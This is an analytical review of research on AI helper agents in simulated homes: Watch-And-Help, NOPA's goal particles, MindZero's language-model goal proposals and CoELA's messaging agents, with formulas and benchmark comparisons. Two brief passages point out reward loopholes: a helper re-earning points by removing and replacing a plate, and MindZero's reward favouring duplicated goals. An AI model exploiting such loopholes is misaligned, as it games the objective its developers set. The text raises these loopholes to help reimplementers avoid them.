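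The paper's abstract claims that MindZero significantly outperforms model-based methods in accuracy and efficiency, which is true when they use the same small models. AutoToM with Gemini 3 Flash scored higher, but its 2.4-point lead over the best MindZero model could be due to chance with 600 questions. The difference in computation is much clearer. MindZero with Llama-3.2-3B used 4.4 trillion calculations per question, while AutoToM with the largest open model, Qwen3-235B, used 390 trillion and scored 10 points lower.

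None of these systems reached the 93% that people scored in the original study, but the comparison predates the current frontier models. A newer household test suggests that some of those models track beliefs far better. In *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview correctly identified 99.4% of a person's household beliefs, GPT-6.1 Sol 94.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 71.2%.

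When the test also supplied a record of what the person had access to, Claude's accuracy rose to 92.3%. Claude was wrong in 35.7% of cases where the person had received no new evidence, against 7.6% of cases where the person's belief should have changed. The much smaller Qwen-4B had a similar weakness, recovering 93.1% of the facts about the home but only 33.8% of those about what the person had access to.

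This test measures beliefs, not goals, so its scores don't apply to MMToM-QA or the Watch phase. They are still relevant to inverse planning in a home that the main agent can only partly see. An observer that wrongly assumes the main agent knows where the wine glass is will misinterpret why the agent opens other cupboards first.

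## Helping with a goal inferred once

The original Watch-And-Help helpers infer the goal during the Watch phase and never reconsider it, though they make a new plan at every step, as the main agent does. If the recognition network wrongly adds a fork to a goal of two plates and a wine glass, the fork stays in the helper's goal for the whole episode.

### Choosing a subgoal, then an action

Puig and colleagues divide each helper's decision into two levels. At every step, the high level picks one predicate from the inferred goal as a subgoal, such as ON(wineglass, dinnertable). The low level then finds an action that leads towards it.

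This keeps the search manageable, because choosing among a handful of unfinished predicates is a far smaller problem than searching over sequences of actions. With an average of 167 possible actions per step, there are about 4.7 million sequences of three actions, and fetching a glass usually takes many more than three. Most of those sequences are useless, because actions have strict preconditions and the reward comes only at the end of a long task. Puig and colleagues use either a planner or a trained network at each level, which gives them three main helpers.

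### The planner helper

The planner helper runs nearly the same program as the main agent, with tree search to order the subgoals and regression planning to find the actions. It has its own view of the home and its own belief about where objects are. If the main agent checked the fridge while the helper was in the bedroom, the helper may still look for the glass in the fridge.

Suppose plates 12 and 52 are on the kitchen counter, neither agent has seen wine glass 7, and the main agent sets off for a cupboard to look for it. A planner helper given the true goal can also see the main agent's plan. It removes the subgoal the main agent is pursuing from its own list, so it leaves the glass to the main agent and fetches a plate. A helper working from an inferred goal can't see the plan, so it keeps all three objects on its list and may walk to the same cupboard.

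The true-goal version therefore has both a correct goal and knowledge of what the main agent will do next, so comparing it with the inferred-goal version overstates how much improving goal recognition alone would help. A tester could separate the two effects by giving the planner the true goal and turning off subgoal removal.

### The hybrid helper

The hybrid helper replaces the tree search with a network trained with reinforcement learning and keeps the regression planner. The network receives the visible objects and the goal, and outputs a class of object and a class of destination, such as "plate" and "dinner table". The software then picks a matching plate at random from a layout sampled from the helper's belief. The tree search chooses between individual plates, so it can select a nearby one.

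Under the reward described earlier (2 points per satisfied predicate, minus 0.1 per step), satisfying one predicate offsets the penalty for 20 steps. Since the main agent's successes count too, the helper gains nothing by reaching a plate first. But the helper also earns points while it stands still and the main agent works, which makes it harder for the network to learn which of the helper's actions were useful. Anyone reimplementing this reward should check that the helper can't earn the 2 points again by taking a plate off the table and putting it back.

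Puig and colleagues first trained the network alone in the home, then fine-tuned it with the main agent present. The instructions for their code describe different stages. The helper can teleport to its destination in one stage and has to walk in the next, and each stage is set to 100,000 episodes. The learning rate and batch size also differ from those in the paper, so a team that retrains the hybrid should state which settings it used. If each of the five parallel simulators in those settings ran ten actions per second, one stage could take nearly six days, whereas the planner needs no training.

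During training, the hybrid always had the true goal and never worked beside a main agent with a different one, so it had no opportunity to learn to give way.

### The fully learned helper

The fully learned helper uses the hybrid's high-level network but replaces the regression planner with additional trained networks. At each step, these networks pick an action (open, close, grab, put, walk or follow) and a visible object. The simulator doesn't execute combinations that make no sense, such as grabbing a table.

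Puig and colleagues trained the low-level policy in two phases, with the helper alone in the home and one predicate as its target. In the first phase, which took 100,000 episodes, the helper learned to grab the right class of object, and each episode ended once it did. In the second, which took 26,000 episodes, another network learned to call the grabbing network and then put the object in the right place. The helper earned 0.05 points for being near the right object or destination and 10 points for a correct grab or placement. It also had to predict which visible objects were close enough to touch, which made learning much more efficient.

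Puig and colleagues trained the two levels separately and joined them afterwards, so the low level was never trained with the main agent moving around the home, or with a high level that could switch subgoals before finishing the current one.

### Which helpers helped

Puig and colleagues ran these helpers on the 100 single-activity test tasks. They also ran two *oracles*, which have information a real helper wouldn't have.

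| Helper | What picks the subgoal | What picks the actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, inferred goal | Tree search | Regression planner | Effective help |
| Planner, true goal | Tree search, without the main agent's current subgoal | Regression planner | Best of the helpers without full knowledge of the home |
| Hybrid, inferred goal | Trained network | Regression planner | Effective help |
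| Fully learned | The same trained network | Trained networks | No better than random actions |
| Random | None | Chance | No significant difference from the main agent alone |
| Helper oracle | Tree search, true goal, full knowledge of the home | Regression planner | Upper bound |
| Double oracle | As above, and the main agent also has full knowledge | Regression planner | Upper bound |

The hybrid and the fully learned helper use the same high-level network, so the difference between them comes from the low level. According to Puig and colleagues, the high-level network chose reasonable predicates. In most failures, the helper picked up the right object but didn't get it to its destination.

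Several causes are plausible, though the experiment didn't separate them. The placing phase had about a quarter as many training episodes as the grabbing phase. Placing also requires a longer chain of steps, since the helper has to find the destination while carrying something. For 11 of the 30 predicate types, the destination is a fridge or dishwasher, which the helper may have to open first. Failing at this point can be worse than doing nothing, because the main agent can't use a plate the helper is holding.

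The result shows that a helper needs reliable basic skills before its choice of subgoals can matter. It is weak evidence against learned control in general, since these were small networks from 2020, trained for a few weeks at most.

The helper oracle still has to divide the work and move objects, but it never searches. The difference in time between it and the true-goal planner shows roughly how much time the helper loses searching. The double oracle is harder to interpret because its main agent's own knowledge would let it finish sooner even without help, which accounts for part of any gain over the ordinary main agent. Both oracles are only approximate upper bounds, because the tree search samples its plans and can miss the best one.

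Puig and colleagues give the success rates and speedups for these tasks only in charts, so a team that needs exact figures has to rerun the helpers. Their code includes test commands for the main agent alone, the random helper, the planner with true, inferred and random goals, and the hybrid with its trained weights, but the instructions list none for the fully learned helper. The instructions also require version 2.2.0 of the simulator, while MindZero used version 2.2.4.

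In the later online benchmark, Puig and colleagues measured a speedup of 1.29 for a planner with the true goal, which is more than twice as fast as the main agent alone. But both agents could see the whole home and the tasks were different, so this figure can't replace the missing ones.

### Faster on average, but with more failures

Puig and colleagues report scores for the second test set, whose goals mix two activities. They tested the best-performing helper, the planner with an inferred goal.

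| | Success rate | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent alone | 95.4% | – |
| Main agent with the planner helper | 88.6% | 0.21 |

With five runs of each of the 100 tasks, these success rates mean that the main agent failed in 23 of 500 runs by itself and in 57 of 500 with help. A speedup of 0.21 means that a task that takes 100 steps alone takes about 83 with the helper. The reported standard errors on the success rates are one to two percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase in failures.

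Puig and colleagues attribute the decline from the first test set to goal recognition, which was much worse on mixed activities. If the network misses a predicate, the main agent probably loses only time, because it does that part of the chore alone. If the network adds a wrong predicate, the helper may carry off something the main agent needs, and the two can keep undoing each other's work, as happened with the wine glass when the planner played the main agent.

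Precision may therefore matter more than recall when a helper acts on one fixed guess. A builder could test this by having the helper pursue only the predicates that the network predicts with high confidence, which should reduce interference, though the helper would also do less.

The main agent's 95.4% success rate leaves little room for a helper to improve it. On these tasks, a good helper would mainly increase the speedup, and a drop in the success rate suggests that the helper is getting in the way.

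### How the helpers affected the main agent

Puig and colleagues also examined replays to see how a helper changes what the main agent does. The most obvious benefit is dividing the work. In one replay, both agents go for the same fork, so one wastes a trip. In another, the helper predicts the main agent's plan and does something else. Subgoal removal in the true-goal planner divides the work directly, but it covers only the main agent's current subgoal, so the helper can still take the plate that the main agent intends to fetch next.

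Helpers also save time by revealing objects. In an example from Puig and colleagues' conference slides, a main agent is looking for wine. The helper opens a cabinet with the bottle inside, and the main agent sees it, walks over and takes it. Opening a cupboard without the bottle would also help, because the main agent could then skip it. This works only if the main agent is in the room, or enters it while the door is open.

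None of the helpers opens a cabinet to show the main agent what is inside. Their high level can choose only predicates from the goal, and showing the main agent something isn't one of them. When an opened cabinet does help the main agent, it is a side effect of the helper's own search or, for the random helper, chance. To show the main agent the contents deliberately, a helper would need a model of what the main agent doesn't know and a subgoal of giving it that information.

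The two-level design can lead the helper to block the main agent's path. The planner plans routes separately from subgoals, and it can't predict the main agent's route. In a narrow kitchen, the helper may end up between the main agent and the fridge. Puig and colleagues conclude that a better helper should plan at both levels. Planning every movement would bring back the huge search that the split avoids, so a first attempt might check only the next few steps for collisions.

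A helper can also give the main agent a *false belief*, even when it knows the goal perfectly. In the earlier example, the goal was to put two apples and a cupcake in the fridge, so moving an apple out of a cabinet was useful work. But the main agent lost time because it hadn't seen the helper move the apple. To avoid this, the helper would also have to keep track of what the main agent has seen.

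### When the main agent corrects the helper

A wrongly inferred goal causes a more persistent problem because the planner helper works on any predicate in that goal that is currently false. In the wine glass loop, IN(wineglass, dishwasher) becomes false each time the main agent takes the glass out, so the helper puts it back.

Puig and colleagues saw many conflicts between the helper and the main agent when they gave the helper's planner random goals. They concluded that a helper should adjust its inferred goal by watching the main agent in the new home, and that a correction from that agent suggests the helper inferred the wrong goal.

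A single correction can be strong evidence that the helper inferred the wrong goal. Suppose the helper assigns a 90% probability to the glass belonging in the dishwasher and 10% to it belonging on the table. A main agent that was loading the dishwasher would rarely take a glass back out, say 2% of the time, while one that was setting the table might do it half the time. Bayes' rule gives 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 for the dishwasher and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for the table, so the probability of the table rises from 10% to 74%. A second correction would raise it to 99%. People are less predictable than the planner, and someone might take a glass out to rinse it, so a helper working with people should update its estimate more slowly.

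These baselines keep the goal fixed, though the rules of Watch-And-Help don't require it. A helper can start from the demonstration and keep updating its inferred goal while it works. In Online Watch-And-Help, Puig and colleagues made updating necessary by dropping the demonstration. In MindZero's household tests, Zhang and colleagues also update the inferred goal at each step, but they still use NOPA's planner to turn it into helping actions.

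## Revising the goal while helping

The helper in Online Watch-And-Help sees no demonstration, so it starts with 661 possible goals and can infer the right one only from the main agent's actions. At each step, the helper updates its estimate of the goal and acts on it, then observes the main agent's action and the new state of the home.

In the original benchmark, watching took no time away from helping. Here, each step the helper spends watching is a step not spent carrying something, but acting on a wrong guess can waste more steps than waiting. Suppose the helper holds a plate that belongs on either the kitchen table or the coffee table. Taking it to the right table saves the main agent 10 steps, and taking it to the wrong one adds 12, because someone has to fetch it back. Within three steps, the helper will be able to tell from the main agent's route which table is right. Waiting therefore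 saves 10 − 3 = 7 steps, while going now saves an average of 10*p* − 12(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the helper's guess is right. Going now is better only if *p* is above 86%.

The helper can sometimes avoid this choice. If both goals require a second plate, it can use the three steps to fetch that plate without wasting any of them.

### How NOPA keeps several goals in play

NOPA, the helper that Puig and colleagues built for this benchmark, holds up to 20 possible goals at once. A neural network proposes them, and a planner checks them against the main agent's behaviour.

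The network's input is the change in the count of each of 136 predicate types since the start of the episode, such as one more fork on the kitchen table. It outputs a probability distribution over goals, and NOPA samples 20 goals from it. Puig and colleagues left out the intermediate states because the training episodes show the main agent working alone, and the sequence of changes can look very different once a helper joins.

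These counts don't record who moved each object. If the helper puts a fork on the wrong table, the network may therefore propose more goals involving that table. The next stage should limit the effect of such mistakes because it uses only the main agent's actions.

For each proposed goal, NOPA uses the main agent's planner to predict that agent's next 15 steps. A goal together with its predicted plan is called a *particle*. After each action by the main agent, NOPA drops the particles whose plans don't contain that action. When none are left, or when 15 steps have passed, the network proposes 20 new goals from the latest state. Two particles can share a goal but have different plans, so fetching forks before plates doesn't necessarily rule out table-setting.

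NOPA's test removes a goal that fits an action badly, whereas Bayes' rule would only lower its probability. The new draws partly make up for this, since the network can propose a removed goal again. The test can also produce false certainty, because NOPA treats the surviving particles as equally likely. If only one of the 20 survives, its goal gets a probability of 100% until the main agent's actions contradict it or the 15 steps run out. A builder could prevent this by drawing new goals whenever fewer than, for example, ten particles remain.

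This scheme saves time. Planning for 20 goals takes about one second, compared with 33 seconds for all 661, and checking a new action against existing plans takes almost no time. The helper's own planning takes more time, since NOPA also runs a search for every subgoal it considers.

### How NOPA chooses what to do

NOPA's planner considers three kinds of subgoal: predicates in the surviving goals, conditions that come up along the way in the predicted plans (such as the main agent holding an apple), and conditions that were true at the start of the episode. It scores each subgoal $e$ by

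$$V(e) = w_r\,p(e)\,\max(L_M(e)-L_H(e),\,0) \;-\; w_c\,L_H(e) \;-\; w_m\big(D(s^0,\hat{s}(e)) - D(s^0,s^t)\big).$$

Here $p(e)$ is the share of surviving particles that include the subgoal. $L_M(e)$ is the number of steps the main agent would need to reach it, and $L_H(e)$ is the number the helper would need. The first term is the expected number of steps saved, and the second is the helper's effort. In the third term, $D$ measures how much two states of the home differ, so the term is positive if the subgoal would take the home further from its starting state $s^0$ than it is now. The weights are 1, 1 and 5.

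Suppose the main agent wants an apple, and NOPA holds 20 particles. In ten of them the apple belongs in the fridge, and in the other ten on the kitchen table. In all 20 plans, the main agent picks up the apple 12 steps from now and puts it down three steps later. The helper is next to the apple and can hand it to the main agent in three steps or put it in either place in four. If $D$ counts one moved apple as one unit of difference, the scores are as follows.

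| Subgoal | $p(e)$ | $L_M$ | $L_H$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent holds the apple | 1.0 | 12 | 3 | 9 − 3 − 5 = 1 |
| Apple in the fridge | 0.5 | 15 | 4 | 5.5 − 4 − 5 = −3.5 |
| Apple on the kitchen table | 0.5 | 15 | 4 | 5.5 − 4 − 5 = −3.5 |
| Apple stays where it is | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The helper hands over the apple because doing so helps under both goals. It would choose the fridge only if at least 19 of the 20 particles had the fridge as the goal. Puig and colleagues saw this in their tests, where the helper handed an apple to a main agent standing right next to the fridge.

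The last row shows how NOPA decides to wait. A condition that was true at the start and is still true scores zero because it saves no effort, requires none and leaves the environment unchanged. The helper therefore stays idle until another subgoal scores above zero.

The third term also makes the helper put back a fork that nobody needs, which earns it 5 points minus the steps the trip takes.

The formula requires much less certainty for work the main agent won't get to soon. The predicted plans cover only 15 steps, and if a predicate is in a goal but not in any plan, NOPA sets $L_M$ to a fixed 100 steps. Under these settings, a delivery that takes the helper 15 steps scores above zero when at least five of the 20 particles include it (0.25 × 85 − 15 − 5 = 1.25). That is 25%, compared with 86% in the plate example. The threshold is this low because the formula has no term for the time it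 takes to undo a wrong delivery, apart from the small penalty for changing the home. If the helper delivers things to the wrong place, a builder could lower the 100 or add such a term.

### One episode with NOPA

Puig and colleagues trace NOPA's estimate of the goal through a test episode where the main agent sets the kitchen table for three people. At step 2, the main agent walks towards the dishwasher, and NOPA drops the goals that involve nearby objects outside it, such as apples and salmon. At step 8, the main agent grabs a fork. NOPA now estimates with high confidence that the goal is to set a table for at least one person, so at step 9 the helper takes its first action, going to fetch a plate. At step 10, the main agent heads for the kitchen table, which settles the location.

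The helper started moving before it knew which table to set or for how many people, because any table-setting goal needs at least one plate. It then raised its estimate of the number of places as the main agent collected more objects, and avoided picking up extra objects.

### What each part of NOPA contributes

Puig and colleagues compared NOPA with four simpler helpers and with versions of NOPA that each lacked one part. The paper shows these helpers' speedups only in a chart but describes the differences in the text.

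| Helper | How it differs from NOPA | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single best guess | Plans for the network's most probable goal at each step | Slower, especially when the network has little training data |
| Vote on actions | Plans for every surviving goal and takes the most common first action | Slower |
| Empowerment | Draws goals at random and pursues the most common intermediate condition | Low speedup |
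| Random goal | Picks one goal at the start and keeps it | Slower |
| No trained network | Draws proposals uniformly from all goals | Much less accurate goal inference |
| No inverse planning | Keeps proposals that don't fit the main agent's actions | Significantly slower, and accurate only later in the episode |
| No returning of objects | Ignores changes to the home | Marginally slower, with more unnecessary changes |

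The single-best-guess helper is the strongest method from the original Watch-And-Help, adapted to update its guess at each step. It is the most useful comparison because it shows that updating the guess is not enough. It still acts on only one goal at a time, and it loses to NOPA, which weighs several. The gap widened when Puig and colleagues trained the network on 300 episodes instead of 6,000, so NOPA's advantage is larger when the guesses are worse.

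The empowerment helper tests whether a helper needs to infer a goal. It looks for conditions that would be useful whatever the main agent wants. This approach worked in some other settings in earlier research, but a home contains too many objects the main agent has no use for, so it doesn't work well there.

Puig and colleagues also ran 40 trials in which 10 people played the main agent. The trials covered 10 of the test episodes and four conditions: working alone, with NOPA, with the single-best-guess helper and with the random-goal helper. The three helpers ranked in the same order as they did with the planner. NOPA's speedup with people didn't differ significantly from its speedup with the planner (p = .40).

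With forty trials over ten episodes and four conditions, each combination had about one trial. Each speedup therefore compares a single run alone with a single run with help, possibly by different people, so one participant who was slow to learn the interface could greatly change an episode's result. The ranking is probably right, since it matches the larger simulated test. The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that NOPA helps people as much as it helps the planner, because a test with ten episodes could detect only a large gap.

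### Training a language model to explain what it sees

NOPA's network can propose only the kinds of goal it saw in training, and it needs examples labelled with the true goal. MindZero, by Zhang and colleagues, removes the need for labels. A language model reads a description of the home and of the main agent's actions, and writes ten possible goals with a probability for each. During training, it earns a reward when these goals explain what the main agent has done. The reward is

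$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\big[\log P(a_{1:t}\mid m_i, s_{1:t}) + \log P(m_i)\big] \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i \log q_i,$$

where $m_i$ is one of the $N$ proposed goals and $q_i$ is the probability the model gives it.

The first term is the *action likelihood*, or how probable the main agent's actions so far would be if $m_i$ were its goal. The second is the *prior*, or how plausible the goal is in itself. Without the prior, the model could get a high reward with a goal that includes every object in the home, because such a goal would explain almost any action. The prior gives low scores to goals like putting an apple in the dishwasher, or setting a table with very different numbers of plates and forks. The last term is the *entropy* of the probabilities, which is higher when the model spreads probability over several goals.

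For example, suppose the model proposes two goals, setting the table and loading the dishwasher, and the likelihood times the prior is 0.06 for the first and 0.02 for the second.

| Table-setting / dishwasher | Likelihood and prior | Entropy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | −2.81 | 0 | −2.81 |
| 75% / 25% | −3.09 | 0.56 | −2.53 |
| 50% / 50% | −3.36 | 0.69 | −2.67 |

The best answer is 75% to 25%, the same 3:1 ratio as 0.06 to 0.02 and the result Bayes' rule gives for these two goals. Without the entropy column, the best answer would be 100% for table-setting, so training would push the model towards certainty even when the evidence is mixed.

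The formula also rewards listing the same goal twice. A model that lists table-setting twice, at 50% each, scores −2.81 + 0.69 = −2.12, which is better than any honest answer in the table. Reimplementations can avoid this by merging identical goals before scoring them.

In the household tests, a much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, provides both the likelihood and the prior. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples 32 answers to each prompt, scores them all and adjusts the model towards the better ones. Zhang and colleagues used only 20 training episodes (968 steps), compared with 6,000 episodes for NOPA's network. However, they used eight H100 graphics processors, four of them just to run the scoring model.

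MindZero gets some information about the benchmark from outside these episodes. Its prompt lists the five types of task and specifies that all the objects will end up in one place. The prior also matches the benchmark's templates, which always have equal numbers of plates and forks. The prompt and prior would be less helpful with someone who wanted four plates and two forks, or who put the milk away while setting the table.

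### MindZero's results

Zhang and colleagues kept NOPA's planner to plan the helper's actions and changed only the source of the goals. They give speedups as percentages, so 19.1% here is 0.191 in the earlier papers. The last column is the computation used, in trillions of operations.

| Source of the goals | Speedup | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Random goal | −2.2% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 1.7% | 656 |
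| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 2.3% | 213 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% | not public |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.3% | 1,102 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.7% | not public |
| MindZero with Llama-3.2-3B | 4.3% | 235 |
| MindZero with Llama-3.1-8B | 17.4% | 608 |
| MindZero with Qwen3-4B | 19.1% | 201 |

"Untrained" here means without MindZero's training. That training raised the four-billion-parameter Qwen model from 2.3% to 19.1%, above the 12.3% of the much larger Qwen model that scored its answers. A model can plausibly outperform its scorer because judging whether a proposed goal fits some actions is easier than coming up with the goal. Llama-3.2-3B probably did poorly because of how it was prepared. It couldn't produce answers in the required format, so Zhang and colleagues first trained it on answers from Llama-3.1-8B, and it seems to have picked up the poor quality of those answers.

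The Qwen3-4B version of the method achieved a speedup of 17.0% without the prior, 10.3% with one goal instead of ten, and 5.2% without the entropy term. The last two changes caused the large drops, and both make the model commit to a single goal too early. It is less clear why removing the entropy term does more harm than allowing only one goal, since both should leave the helper with one confident guess.

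The differences between the top rows are too small to rank the helpers. The test has 16 episodes, four for each of four task types (excluding the snack task), with three runs per episode. The training episodes average 48 steps, and at that length 19.1% and 17.7% differ by about half a step per episode. The table gives no margins of error. In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues claim the best speedup with both simulated and real people, but Gemini 3 Flash had the higher average in the human test.

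Zhang and colleagues also ran the large models without extended reasoning, because a helper has to decide in real time. But the simulator waits for each agent and speedup counts only steps, so the benchmark wouldn't have penalised slower answers. Reasoning raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on the household questions by 8.5 points, so the 9.4% may understate what it could do as a helper. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash are also no longer their makers' newest models, and a current one might do better still.

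The paper also lists apartment 3 in both the training set (0, 1, 2, 3 and 5) and the test set (3 and 6), although it describes the two sets as different. VirtualHome has seven apartments, and number 4 is missing from both lists, so one of the 3s is probably a misprint. If the overlap is real, it favours MindZero over the large models, which were not trained on any of the apartments. The released datasets should show which apartments were used.

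The table has no row for NOPA's original network, so it doesn't show whether a language model proposes better goals than that much smaller network from 2023. It also leaves out a planner that is given the true goal. In Puig and colleagues' test, such a planner reached a speedup of 129%, nearly seven times MindZero's best. The episodes differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the size of the gap suggests that MindZero could still help much more than it does.

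### Whether the helper sees the whole home

The two papers appear to contradict each other about what the helper can see. Puig and colleagues define the problem with both agents observing the complete state of the home, and they name partial observation as future work. Zhang and colleagues list "partial observability" among the difficulties of the household test.

The example prompt in the MindZero paper supports the first reading. At the start of an episode, with the main agent in the kitchen, it lists the contents of the fridge, the microwave and four kitchen cabinets, and the objects in the bedroom and living room. A helper that could see only its own room, and not inside closed cupboards, would not have this information. Zhang and colleagues may be using "partial observability" to refer to the hidden goal, which Puig and colleagues also describe as partially observable. A tester should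 therefore treat both sets of results as coming from a helper with full knowledge of the home. A helper without that knowledge would lose time searching, as the helper does in Watch-And-Help.

The phrase "walks towards the kitchencabinet" in the prompt doesn't identify which of the home's four kitchen cabinets the main agent is approaching. One holds an apple and three forks, and another holds only condiment bottles, so the agent's choice is strong evidence about its goal. NOPA's planner works with numbered objects and can tell the cabinets apart. Adding the numbers to the prompt would be an easy way to improve a language-model helper.

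### Inferring the goal afresh at each step

*AutoToM* could also supply a helper with goals, without any training. Its first version, from February 2025, reports results on five question-answering benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues left it out of MindZero's helping tests because it is slow. On the household questions, it used about 14 times as much computation as MindZero when both used Qwen3-4B.

As a helper, the method would begin at each step with the main agent's latest action and a minimal model of its mind, perhaps only a goal. Once the language model has proposed possible values and estimated their likelihoods, the method scores its own model of the situation by

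$$U = -H(P) - \alpha\,|M|,$$

where $H(P)$ is the entropy of the answer, $|M|$ is the number of mental variables and $\alpha$ is a small cost for each one. If $U$ is below a threshold, the method adds a variable, such as a belief, or takes in the step before. In one of the paper's examples, two answers are equally likely, so the entropy is 0.693 and the cost is 0.04. The resulting score of −0.733 is below the threshold of −0.693, so the method continues.

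This rule suits questions that have a definite answer in the text. In an online task, the evidence may be ambiguous. Ten equally likely goals have an entropy of 2.3, and no extra variable will change that if the main agent has only walked across the kitchen. The method would then make more language-model calls to go back through the earlier steps and still be uncertain. It would also prefer whichever model of the situation gives the most confident answer, whereas MindZero's reward favors keeping alternatives open. A helper that uses the method could stop the search after a fixed number of steps and pass the uncertain result to NOPA's planner, which can act on it.

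In its tests, accuracy fell substantially when the method used only the latest step of the history. Using every step cost more and also lowered accuracy, probably because irrelevant actions distracted the language model.

### Committing too early, too late or not at all

MindZero's other helping test takes place on a 10-by-10 grid with eight coloured objects. The simulated person wants to put two particular objects side by side, and the helper has to work out which two. MindZero reached speedups of 23.0% and 24.5% with two Qwen models, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both scored 0.0%. Their guesses changed so often that the helper kept changing direction and never picked up an object before the task ended.

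The comparison favours MindZero, because its prompt explains that the person always goes for the nearer object first, while the prompts for the untrained models give no such rule. Still, the failure shows that a helper can be right on average about the goal and yet be useless if it turns around every time the probabilities shift. The original planner partner avoids a similar problem by keeping its sampled layout of the home until an observation contradicts it, and NOPA does so by keeping its particles for up to 15 steps.

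*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) provides evidence of the opposite failure in agents that share a task. Agents that predicted their partner's next action had lower success rates than agents that didn't in all fifteen comparisons, by 2.1 to 7.1 percentage points. They mentioned their partner far more often in their reasoning but completed less of the task. The paper attributes the drop mainly to premature commitment rather than duplicated work. An agent skips part of the job because it predicts that its partner will do it, and if the prediction is wrong, nobody does it.

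The smallest drop came from a Gemini model that could see what its partner was currently doing, and the largest from a DeepSeek model with no shared information. The two cases differ in both model and information, so they can't show which mattered more. NOPA is less exposed to this failure because it checks each prediction against the main agent's next action. Its formula also rewards doing a subgoal sooner than the main agent would, and it has no rule that treats the main agent's predicted work as done.

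A single speedup figure does not show which of these failures occurred. A tester can distinguish them by recording three things in each episode: the step at which the helper first touches an object, the probability it gave the true goal at that moment, and how many subgoals it abandoned before finishing them. A helper that commits too early will touch an object early, while giving the true goal a low probability. One that keeps switching goals will abandon many subgoals. A helper that starts late, after giving the true goal a high probability, is waiting for more certainty than it needs.

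## Adding messages between the agents

The helpers in Online Watch-And-Help can't exchange messages with the main agent, so they need many steps to infer what it could tell them in one message. The best-known benchmarks that include messages, however, use them for other purposes.

Messages serve different purposes in two kinds of task. In C-WAH and TDW-MAT, two equal agents share a known goal and use messages to divide the work. In assistance tasks, the helper still has to learn what the person needs, and messages give it extra evidence. Ying and colleagues define both cases in the GOMA paper and run their household tests on the assistance case.

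### What C-WAH and TDW-MAT ask of the agents

Zhang and colleagues built C-WAH by adding messages to Watch-And-Help, and TDW-MAT by adding a second agent and messages to the ThreeDWorld Transport Challenge.

| | C-WAH | TDW-MAT |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Three to five object placements | Bring ten objects to a bed |
| Test set | 10 episodes, two from each of five activities | 24 episodes, half with food and half with items such as pens and purses |
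| What an agent sees | Everything in its room except the insides of closed containers, as symbols; or colour and depth images | Colour and depth images, with exact object labels as an option |
| Time limit | 250 steps | 3,000 frames |
| Cost of a message | One step, for up to 500 characters | One frame per 500 characters |

Because of the difference in the last row, an agent that talks too much loses substantial time in C-WAH but almost none in TDW-MAT. In C-WAH, sending a message takes as long as opening a cupboard. In TDW-MAT, a physical errand lasts hundreds of frames. In one episode that Zhang and colleagues print, an agent spent one frame on a message and then 295 frames fetching a basket.

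TDW-MAT keeps the Transport Challenge's containers. A basket or tray holds up to three objects, but it stays at the bed after delivery, so the agent can't use it again.

Both benchmarks drop the Watch phase, so the agents no longer have to infer a goal. C-WAH also replaces the reading activity with afternoon tea, which removes the only two predicates that the main agent had to satisfy itself (holding the book and sitting on the sofa), so either agent can now do any part of the job. Each agent knows only three things that the other doesn't: where it has looked, what it has done and what it intends to do next. Those are therefore the only useful things to talk about.

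### One decision by CoELA

Zhang and colleagues built an agent for both tasks, CoELA (Cooperative Embodied Language Agent). It has five modules, two of which call a language model (GPT-4 in the main experiments).

In one C-WAH example, two agents, Alice and Bob, have to put a wine, a pancake, a poundcake, a juice and an apple on the kitchen table. Alice is in the kitchen and has to choose her next action.

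The *perception* module turns what she observes into a list of objects and positions. Symbolic input needs little processing. In TDW-MAT, a trained image network outlines each object, and the software combines the outlines with the depth image to draw a floor map divided into 12.5 cm squares.

The *memory* module stores three kinds of information. The first is what Alice knows about the home: there is an apple in the kitchen, nine kitchen containers are unopened, the living room and bedroom count as unexplored, and Bob is nearby with another apple. This can be out of date, because Bob may have moved something since she last saw it. The second is her recent actions and the recent messages. The third is code for actions such as fetching an object.

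The *communication* module then drafts a message without sending it. It converts the memory into text and prompts the language model for an accurate, helpful and brief message. In this case, the draft is a request for Bob to put his apple on the table and check the bedroom while Alice searches the rest of the kitchen.

The *planning* module then calls the language model a second time, with a lettered list of 14 options. Option A is to send the draft. The others are to explore one of two rooms, check one of ten unopened containers, or pick up the apple. The model reasons step by step and chooses to check a kitchen cabinet, so Alice never sends the message. The choice is sensible because Bob had already said he would look in the bedroom.

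Finally, the *execution* module finds the shortest route to the cabinet and produces the individual movements. Zhang and colleagues also tried letting the language model choose every movement, but that was slow, and the agents struggled to finish any task.

Writing the message first lets the planner weigh its wording against the other actions Alice could take in that step. This requires an extra model call at every decision, even when she sends nothing.

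The communication that Zhang and colleagues describe as "emergent" is only partly emergent. The prompt begins every dialogue with two scripted messages, in which Alice and Bob each promise to report goal objects and finished subgoals and to ask for help when necessary. Sharing progress and asking for help are also among the main behaviours the paper lists as examples of good communication. *Learn as Individuals, Evolve as a Team* (2025) keeps both opening messages and adds hints drawn from earlier episodes. The agent prompt in *CollabBench* (2026), which pairs agents with a variety of partners in a version of C-WAH, also contains both messages. To find out what a model would say unprompted, a builder would need to remove them.

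### How CoELA compared with planners

Zhang and colleagues compared CoELA with a different planner in each benchmark. The C-WAH planner is based on the tree-search helper in Watch-And-Help, and the TDW-MAT planner follows fixed rules and explores at random. Fewer steps and a higher transport rate mean better performance.

| Team | C-WAH steps, symbols | C-WAH steps, images | TDW-MAT, own vision | TDW-MAT, exact labels |
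|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planner | 111 | 141 | 43% | 50% |
| Two planners | 75 | 103 | 61% | 75% |
| Planner and CoELA | 59 | 94 | 69% | 81% |
| Two CoELA agents (GPT-4) | 57 | 92 | 71% | 85% |
| Two CoELA agents (LLaMA-2) | – | – | 53% | 62% |
| Two CoELA agents (LLaMA-2, further trained) | – | – | 70% | 80% |

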